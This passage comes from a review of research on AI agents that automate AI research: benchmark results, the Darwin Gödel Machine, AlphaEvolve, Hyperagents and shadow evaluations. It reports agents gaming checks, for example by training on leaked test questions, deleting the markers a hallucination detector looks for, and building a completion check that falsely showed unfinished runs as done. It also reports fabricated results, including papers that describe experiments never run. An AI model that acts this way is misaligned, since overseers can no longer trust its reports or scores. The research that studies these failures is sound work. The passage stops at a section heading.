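| Learning from a teacher model | Mathematics problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.121 |
| Training a model to judge answers | Preference score out of 100 | 74.9 | 77.1 | 0.179 |
| Learning from preferences | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.409 |
| Reinforcement learning for images | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.714 |
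| Making a model forget material | Balanced score | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.207 |
| Generating molecules | Prediction error (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.129 |
| Averaging models | Images classified correctly | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.143 |
| Pruning | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.420 |

The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250 across its five effort levels, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worst, with 0.117. Sokoban and pruning account for most of the improvement over the original code. On the other eight tasks, the mean was only about 0.12. The high score for images may overstate the improvement, because the automatic judge that sets the final score also supplies the reward during training, so a model can learn to score higher without making pictures that people like better.

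Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original algorithm. In 19 of these the agent's code never produced a usable model, and in the other 105 it produced a worse one. But about 80 of the 105 scored at least 0.09, and many were so close to the original that the difference could be luck. Many of the small gains could also be luck.

### Changing the run or changing the learning

A separate language model read the submitted code and sorted the changes into those that affect only the run and those that also affect how the model learns. With a bird classifier, for example, training for longer or picking a different saved version would fall in the first group, while giving mistakes on rare species more weight in the loss would fall in the second.

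Of 263 submissions with changes that could be classified, 141 changed only how training was run. The 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. From the lowest reasoning effort to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Claude Opus 5, however, scored highest at medium effort. It solved every Sokoban board at low, medium and high effort, but less than a quarter of them at the two settings above high.

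Agents might do better if they changed the learning more often, but this comparison doesn't establish that. As Chi and colleagues acknowledge, it wasn't randomised, and the stronger models already made such changes more often. Still, the difference holds within four of the five models they classified, and it remains, at 0.182 to 0.128, when they leave out Sokoban. A proper test would randomly assign the same agent to change either the run or the learning.

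The sorting is also open to question. It counts new training data as a change to the learning, although Chi and colleagues elsewhere treat data as a separate level. Only 21 submissions were in the data category, so this probably doesn't change the averages much. People would still need to label a sample of the submissions to check how reliable the language model's judgements are.

### Three successful submissions

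Chi and colleagues examine three submissions in detail. In the pruning task, one agent added training to a method that had none. It changed the rule for choosing which parameters to remove, then trained the pruned model to imitate the original, first layer by layer and then as a whole. Its first attempt had a perplexity of 572, far worse than the method it was meant to improve. The agent traced this to a bug that overwrote the input to the first layer, fixed it, and reduced the perplexity to just over 13.

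In the averaging task, an agent first loaded all 72 models into the chip's memory, which cut the time to score one combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. This let it compare many ways of combining the models. On its own test images, the plain average classified 68.8% correctly. Adding models one at a time reached 70.25%, and learning the weight of each model reached 70.2%.

The agents that solved every Sokoban board abandoned reinforcement learning. They generated many boards, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. One also let the model play, labelled the positions it reached with the correct moves, and added them to the training data, a known technique called DAgger.

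These agents diagnosed problems well and replaced methods that worked badly. But imitation, distillation and DAgger are established methods, and Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one". The Sokoban solution also depends on being able to compute the right move. If a program could already answer every research question correctly, there would be little need to train a research agent.

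### How much the scores mean

A score of 0.166 is better than it sounds, because the optimum is often out of reach. Text isn't fully predictable, so no language model can have a perplexity of 1, and nobody expects a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a hard coding test. The benchmark also has no human comparison, so we don't know whether an expert with the same four hours would score, say, 0.2 or 0.6.

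Some of the gains may have come from more training. The original code and the submissions had the same 12-hour limit, but the original Sokoban run finished in 46 minutes. Agents were told to write a procedure that would make good use of the longer time, and 96% of the classified submissions changed how long the model trained or how often the code saved it. Separating the effect of a better algorithm from that of a longer run would require training the original for just as long.

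Chi and colleagues also test each new algorithm only on the task for which the agent developed it. A better algorithm for Sokoban could help train the next Sokoban model, but it would do little to improve the next research agent. To do that, an agent would have to find a change that also improves the training of agents.

### What agents do when they can choose any method

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) let agents use any method to improve a model, and they almost always used the most common one. Each agent started with a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and had ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score on a particular test. The benchmark used four base models and seven tests, on subjects from mathematics to health advice.

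In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before post-training, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without post-training.

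Every agent relied mainly on training the model to imitate examples. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. The agents spent most of their effort preparing data and adjusting settings, which can be enough for a narrow target. One agent trained a Gemma model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also has to handle many other tasks.

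The test questions were available online, and some agents trained on them. Opus 4.6 performed best but also had the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. A language model checked every run for cheating, and any run it flagged got the base model's score. The hidden evaluator in AI4AI-Bench makes this kind of cheating harder.

By November, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% on PostTrainBench, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), whose own agent reached 39.0%. TrainExplorer lists possible strategies from more than 300 papers, then changes one part of the training at a time to see what each change does. It used the model GLM-5.2, which scored only 31.7% in the general harness Claude Code. TrainExplorer also switched strategies far more often (37.5% compared with 9.5%), so a better harness can make agents less likely to stick to familiar methods. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*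 (2026) instead follows Frontis-MA1's approach, collecting agents' work on many post-training tasks so that developers can train a model on it.

Scores on AI4AI-Bench will probably go out of date just as quickly, because developers have released stronger models since August.

### Learning from feedback on data

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) held nearly everything constant except the training data. Four agents each tried to improve the same Qwen model on six tests of coding, science and mathematics, with 16 hours and $500 of training for each test. In 14 of the 24 cases, the agent beat its first valid attempt by revising the data, which is reasonable evidence that agents can use feedback.

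The paper reports that 78% of the searches that continued after their best result ended with a worse one. The other 22% matched their best result, since no search can end above it. Any trial-and-error process will often finish below its peak, and this does little harm as long as the agent keeps the best version, which the rules allowed. The ten cases in which no revision beat the first attempt are a more serious problem.

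Ding and colleagues found a similar weakness in their data experiments. The agents' scores kept rising on the test that guided their research, but the later gains did not always appear on tests the agents had never used. So although the agents reliably beat random selection overall, a longer search may not keep helping.

### Methods that work in more than one place

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether algorithms developed by agents work beyond the setting in which they were developed. It has 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent can change one component, such as the loss or the update rule, and the new version has to work in at least three settings. Limits on model size and general training settings stop agents from winning with a bigger model or a longer run.

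The best existing human method scores 0.5 in each setting, and the settings are combined with a geometric mean. If a new update rule scores 0.8 in two settings and 0.1 in a third, its total is

$$(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.4$$

which is below the human method, although an ordinary average would put it above. This is a sensible way to test for inheritance, because a method that fails on the next model is of little use to it.

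Agents did not reliably match the human methods, and they were better at tuning than at inventing. More search, computing power or background information did not solve the problem on its own. Lyu and colleagues published in May 2026 and tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so their results cover an earlier generation of models than AI4AI-Bench does.

### Agents against ordinary tuning

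The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch makes it easy to compare agents that rewrite training code with programs that only tune its settings. An agent edits the file that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi and colleagues say that the agent loses to standard tuning programs, even though an agent that can rewrite the code should be able to beat them. They dismiss its edits as something like a search over settings.

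That comparison comes from *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* by Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026). They gave each method 24 hours and ran it three times. TPE and CMA-ES are standard programs that use the results so far to choose the next settings. The original code had an error of about 0.991.

| Method | What it can change | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
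| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 |
| Random choices | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

The weaker Qwen agent lost to TPE and CMA-ES, and when it could change only the settings, it did worse than random choice. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent that edited code was level with both methods, since the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. This is still a poor result, because the agent could rewrite the architecture and the update rule, while TPE and CMA-ES could adjust only 14 numbers.

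Centaur, which did best, combines the two approaches. CMA-ES runs the search, and a language model can override its proposal in about 30% of the trials. In one trial, the model rounded the batch sizes to numbers that suit the hardware and switched to a form of attention that uses less memory. CMA-ES has no such background knowledge, but it keeps track of hundreds of results better than the language model does. Ferreira and colleagues tested only this training task, so the ranking could differ on others.

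In a later experiment, Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, worked on speeding up the training of a small image classifier. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports record results, but an audit found that part of the apparent speedup came from violating the intent of the rules. People had to regrade the solution to determine how much of the improvement was real.

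### ASI-Evolve's new architectures

*ASI-Evolve* makes the strongest claim that AI can invent new methods. Its architecture search ran for 1,773 rounds and produced 1,350 candidates, of which 105 beat DeltaNet, an architecture designed by people. The best candidate beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* puts the comparable improvement by human researchers at 0.34 points.

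This is better evidence of invention than the Sokoban result, since nobody had given the system these designs. But only about 8% of the candidates beat DeltaNet, and the best of 1,350 noisy results will usually look somewhat better than it is. The system also starts with a lot of human knowledge. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said people always propose the purpose of the experiments and the core ideas.

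## The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve: improvements that return to the system

The agents in AI4AI-Bench worked on other models, so an agent that trained a better Sokoban player did not itself improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve did benefit from some of the improvements they made. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, and in 2025 it raised its score on a coding benchmark from 20% to 50%. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 1%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain is much larger, but a higher coding score is only indirect evidence that an agent has become better at improving itself. Experiments in 2026 tested this directly, with mixed results.

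### Tests in place of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. *Goedel Machines*, the paper that sets out the design, claims that every such rewrite is globally optimal, within the limits of what mathematics can prove. It also argues that these limits should not worry us, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either".

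Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They point out that even a seemingly useful tool, such as one for running software tests, may confuse a coding agent if it was designed for a different setup. The simplest way to find out whether the tool helps is to give it to the agent along with some real problems.

Their first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round of the search then has four steps:

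1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent adds this improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents on SWE-bench attempt a further 140.

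The search runs for 80 rounds, and the language models stay the same throughout. The chance of picking agent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the search is nearly three times as likely to pick it. This keeps neglected versions in play. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have thrown them away.

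### From 20% to 50%

SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. These 2025 results used models that are now old. Among open-source agents whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, the best at the time solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks.

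The improvements were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agent gave itself an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single passage. It also started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the final agent scored 38.0%, over seven points more than on the full benchmark. The first agent had scored about 14% on both, so the search had partly fitted the agent to those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks that guided the search and may be somewhat high for the same reason.

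Zhang, Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any rewrites | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

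When the first agent made every rewrite, so that the improver stayed fixed, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting each agent rewrite itself added another 11 points. The archive mattered more, since the system gained only three points without it.

The 11 points may overstate the value of self-modification. A complete run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, whereas the run with a fixed improver cost around $10,000 for the same number of rounds. The difference arose partly because better agents tended to cost more to run. *Dalek* (2026) cites a later study that matched budgets and found that evolving a harness does not consistently beat using more computing power on each task, for example by making more attempts.

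The new harnesses also helped in some settings outside the runs that produced them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the harness from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original harness. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The SWE-bench harness also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the harness developed on that benchmark. But the Polyglot harness, developed with o3-mini, added little more than one point on Polyglot when Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched to either Claude model. They present these gains as evidence of generality, but their small size suggests that some of the changes mainly made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

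### Why a better coder may not be a better improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on what Zhang, Hu and colleagues call a key assumption, that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible because the agent's harness is code. But fixing a bug someone has described is different from working out what a harness lacks. Here o1 makes that diagnosis, using a prompt the agent can't change. An agent could therefore become much better at carrying out o1's suggestions while the quality of those suggestions stayed the same.

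Later agents do seem to have been better at rewriting, at least in that they broke their successors less often. In the complete system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every rewrite. These figures give little indication of how good the working successors were.

The test for inheritance is more direct. It compares the old and new improvers on equal terms. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes this test for robots and adds that both improvers should have the same accumulated experience. Otherwise, the new one may do better only because it has more notes to consult.

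Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, turned the idea into a measurement:

$$\text{imp@}k = S(A_{\text{best}}) - S(A)$$

Here $A$ is the starting agent, $S$ is the score on a final test, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the agent that scores best on a separate validation set, out of up to $k$ new agents that the improver makes from $A$. If an agent grades 20% of exam answers correctly and an improver raises this to 45% within 50 tries, the improver's imp@50 is 0.25. The improver can't change while it is being tested, so imp@k measures its current skill.

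A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to review research papers and design rewards for simulated robots, produced agents that had become good at both tasks. But when asked to improve an agent that grades Olympiad mathematics, they had an imp@50 of 0.0, the same as the agent they had started from. Their earlier progress had not given them a general ability to make better agents. This result doesn't settle the question for coding, where it is most plausible that getting better at the task also makes an agent better at improving agents.

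The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from 2025, chooses parents differently. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, which together form a clade. If one agent solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 42%, while another solves 40% and its descendants average 55%, the second looks like the better parent. The system's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In practice, the search has to estimate these values from the few descendants it can test.

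### Rewriting the improvement procedure

An early system called STOP shows that self-modification can also make performance worse. Its developers gave its program improver its own code to revise. *Dalek* reports that average performance rose from one round to the next with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built on the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the improvement procedure editable. Each of their "hyperagents" is a single program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites agents, and it can change both parts. Some hyperagents wrote themselves a tool for tracking scores across versions and a memory for storing explanations of those scores. One wrote in its memory that the most accurate paper reviewer was too harsh, and suggested combining it with a more balanced version.

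These habits carried over to mathematics grading. After working on paper reviews and robots, the hyperagents had an imp@50 of 0.630 on this new subject, while the starting improver again had 0.0. Transferring only the part that rewrites agents gave 0.620, compared with 0.100 for only the part that does the task. The gain therefore came almost entirely from a better improver. This result is the strongest evidence of this kind so far.

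The gain is less impressive than it looks. The first grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.630 comes from fixing the format. The head start also mostly disappeared over 200 rounds of self-modification on mathematics grading. Experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which the original improver and a rewritten one each worked on a copy of the same improved system, with equal budgets and the same hidden tests. The original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. This supports inheritance, though only for one system at one budget, and the gains still levelled off in later rounds.

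Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, built AIDE², the system whose old and new improvers nearly tied. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Every version had the same dollar budget, which rules out the extra spending that complicates the Darwin Gödel Machine's results. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search.

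AIDE²'s rewritten agent tried several strategies in parallel instead of always refining its best program. It also gave the language model short summaries rather than the full history, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts can leave more of a fixed budget for experiments.

The near-tie came from what Srikanth and colleagues call an ignition test. One of the discovered agents replaced the production agent, which had proposed every rewrite in the eight-day run. The discovered agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but three runs each were too few to show that it was faster. The researchers say a decisive test would cost too much. The question is hard to answer because each data point requires an entire run of self-improvement.

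Such tests also need protection against shortcuts. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), one model rewrites the instructions that guide later improvements. A filter rejects new instructions that mention particular tasks, contain numbers, or tell the system to weaken a check. Without this filter, the new instructions could list answers to specific tasks instead of improving the procedure.

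*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The Hyperagents and MetaRSI results are compatible with this conclusion because both are research systems. But they show that an improver can get measurably better in a limited setting, which the original Darwin Gödel Machine did not establish.

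### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve searches for better versions of an existing program. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator that can score any version of it. In the cycle described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and Gemini models write modified versions. The evaluator scores these, and AlphaEvolve adds the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps programs that differ in traits such as length and complexity, so that the database doesn't fill with near-copies of one early success.

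Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses two models in its search. The faster Gemini Flash produces a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro contributes deeper suggestions. Like ML-Master, AlphaEvolve relies on automatic scores and does not train its models during the search. The important difference is that some of the programs it works on help run Google's data centres and train Gemini.

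Designing the evaluator can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts in mathematics worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. A kernel, a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip, is easier to score because the evaluator can check that the output is correct and measure how long the kernel took to run.

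### What Google saved

The table gives the main results for Google's own systems. The later results come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the first announcement.

| Target | Reported result | Year |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | 2025 |
| A kernel for FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
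| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | 2025 |
| Rules for what to keep in fast memory | Two days of work instead of months | 2026 |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less writing to storage for each unit of data | 2026 |
| Software produced by a compiler | Nearly 9% less storage space | 2026 |

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming generation of Google's AI chips. By May 2026 Google was using it regularly to design the next generation. Gains could also return to the system through these chips, since Google could train later Gemini models on them, but Google DeepMind does not report how much faster the changes make training.

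The 1% figure is also the most recent one for Gemini's training. Google Cloud repeated it in December 2025, and the May 2026 update lists many new uses but gives no new training figure.

### The size of the loop

The 1% is so much smaller than the 23% because the kernel takes up only a small part of Gemini's training. If a part of a computation accounts for a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole computation saves

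$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With $s = 1.23$ and a saving of 0.01, $f$ is about 0.053. The kernel accounted for roughly 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%.

A training run of 100 days would now take 99. If the developers used the extra day for more training, the next Gemini would be trained on about 1% more data. Under the power law that Chi and colleagues use, with $\beta$ at 0.25, its avoidable error would fall by about 0.25%. AlphaEvolve would then run on a model that its own earlier work had improved. This is a closed loop, but the improvement would be too small to notice in the programs AlphaEvolve writes.

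The saving is still worthwhile, because training large models is expensive and 0.7% of Google's computing resources is a lot of hardware. The time it saves people may matter more for research. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which lets researchers try more ideas.

Gains can be much larger when the original code has more room for improvement. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. But AlphaEvolve doesn't run on Klarna's model, so this speedup doesn't improve AlphaEvolve itself. Whether many small savings could compound into something larger is a separate question.

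### What returns and what people fix

The two systems close the loop in different places.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | Its own harness | Programs that people give it, some of which help train Gemini |
| What returns to it | Better tools and working methods | A Gemini model that takes 1% less time to train |
| When the gain returns | In the next round | When Google trains another Gemini model |
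| What people fix | The language models, the diagnosis prompt, the choice of parents and the benchmark | The goal, the starting program and the evaluator |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the tighter loop, because each accepted version can immediately produce another. But the process doesn't change its language model, which limits how much a better harness can improve the system. Hyperagents removed one restriction by making the improvement procedure editable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues still fixed the model, the tasks, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents in their main experiments.

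The evaluation should stay fixed because agents may game it. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from inventing the results of tools they had not used. One agent quickly earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that the detector looked for, while still inventing results. It did this even though the detector's code was hidden from the agents. Such cheating was more common when they could read the code.

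AlphaEvolve affects only how quickly its underlying model, Gemini, trains. People still decide what Gemini learns from and how. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its underlying model, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future agent could do so by rewriting its own training script. They left this out of their experiments because training a large language model takes so much computing power.

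## Shadow evaluations: agents given open research questions

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both depend on a program that scores each candidate. Much AI research has no such program, because researchers first have to work out what evidence would answer their question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors firmly rejected what the agents wrote. Two cases are not much evidence, and developers have since released stronger models. The newer models seem to report their work more honestly, but it's still unclear whether they are any good at choosing what to investigate.

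### What benchmarks and peer review leave out

A benchmark like MLE-bench gives an agent both a goal and a way to score the result. The bird project would be open-ended if the charity asked whether its recordings could show that a species was declining. No program could grade the answer, and the agent would have to decide what would make an answer convincing.

Some developers instead submit AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees review a set of submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI systems also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that are accepted.

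Kirgis and colleagues propose a third method, called shadow evaluation. Researchers with an unpublished paper write down its main question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent works on the question and writes its own paper, which the researchers review as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find their results online or have learned them in training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

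### Two questions and six days

The first question was whether one can break down a language model's persona, the stable patterns in how it behaves, into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The agent had to supply a method, evidence on whether the traits combine independently, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained for.

The second concerned TabPFN and similar models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed if the new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. It also had to explain why the alarm works better on these models than on others.

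Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had $3,000 of credit for the language model, additional credit for GPUs, web access and five days. They could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. Kirgis and colleagues intervened to fix a bug in the harness, add a sixth day, and ask for more readable papers.

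The agents searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis et al. had surveyed twelve colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen. The agents also did no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

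The reviewers' scores were nonetheless low.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and trained a model towards each. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this potentially circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. In the agent's own comparison, changing the model's parameters worked no better than an existing method that adjusts its internal activity. Africa did find it interesting that a model could pick up the style of misaligned answers without giving harmful ones, but suspected that the harmful behaviour never appeared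 because the training sets were small.

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent recommended an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen considered a copy of published methods. The alarm's ROC-AUC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, not much better than guessing.

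### Five failures in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out what had gone wrong. The first problem they describe is the agents' poor judgement about what is publishable. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-made or synthetic datasets and treated the results as settled. The Personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours it got some basic positive results from the first and dropped the other two.

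The agents also responded to design flaws without much creativity. The TabPFN agent's AI reviewer pointed out that a failed test of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's objection. The agent added caveats and narrowed its claims, while a researcher might have built a stronger test or reframed the question. Africa noticed the same pattern in the other run, where the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting". In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance.

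Ineffective backtracking made this worse. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days defending the negative result. It could have given the problem to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents in this way. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their design may have contributed, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not simply report that it had failed.

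Neither agent made good use of its resources. Both spent less than half of their language-model budget, although they could check it at any time. One announced that it was finished with seven hours left before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. A person could do very little to fix a paper in seven hours, but an agent can make hundreds of revisions in a few hours. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in that time because they learned from text about how people work.

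Finally, the agents followed their instructions less closely as the days passed. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had also received one paid review from the best of the outside tools, and one agent never used it.

To check whether the OpenClaw harness caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent did better at finding a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The harness alone therefore probably doesn't explain the failures.

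### How much two cases can show

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa noted privately that the Personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which could be a fair criticism or reflect a preference for a familiar approach. Both reviewers are also coauthors of the evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could influence their research. But the AI reviewers had no stake in either approach and raised many of the same objections, so bias is unlikely to account for both rejections.

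The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. The original authors worked for months, and nobody gave another researcher six days to work on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left time and money unused, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than the number. Those are good reasons to doubt the agents' judgement, but a person might also have failed to write an acceptable paper in six days.

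The results may also be out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a measured limitation is evidence only about one model at one time, since later models have quickly overcome many such limitations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They could not use Fable 5 in the original study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

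### Newer models on open problems

The closest thing to a repeat is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The 15 problems came from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, with no time limit, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions for its problem.

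That result overstates how poorly the agents did, because one missing file was enough to fail, and 128 submissions had inadequate files or records. If papers had been allowed to miss up to a tenth of the scientific conditions, GPT-6 Astra would have passed on four of the 15 problems. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason to be cautious about its lead.

Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, most of these agents misreported their work. Lee and colleagues found that 114 papers failed an integrity check, often because they reported experiments the agents never ran or numbers that contradicted the logs. Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4% of the integrity requirements, compared with 59.5% for Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra passed the whole check on 11 of its 15 papers.

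Some familiar weaknesses remained. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58. In 34 runs, the agents noticed an unmet requirement and carried on without fixing it. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of the script that launched them. It then built its completion check from the same script, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished.

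### Choosing what to investigate

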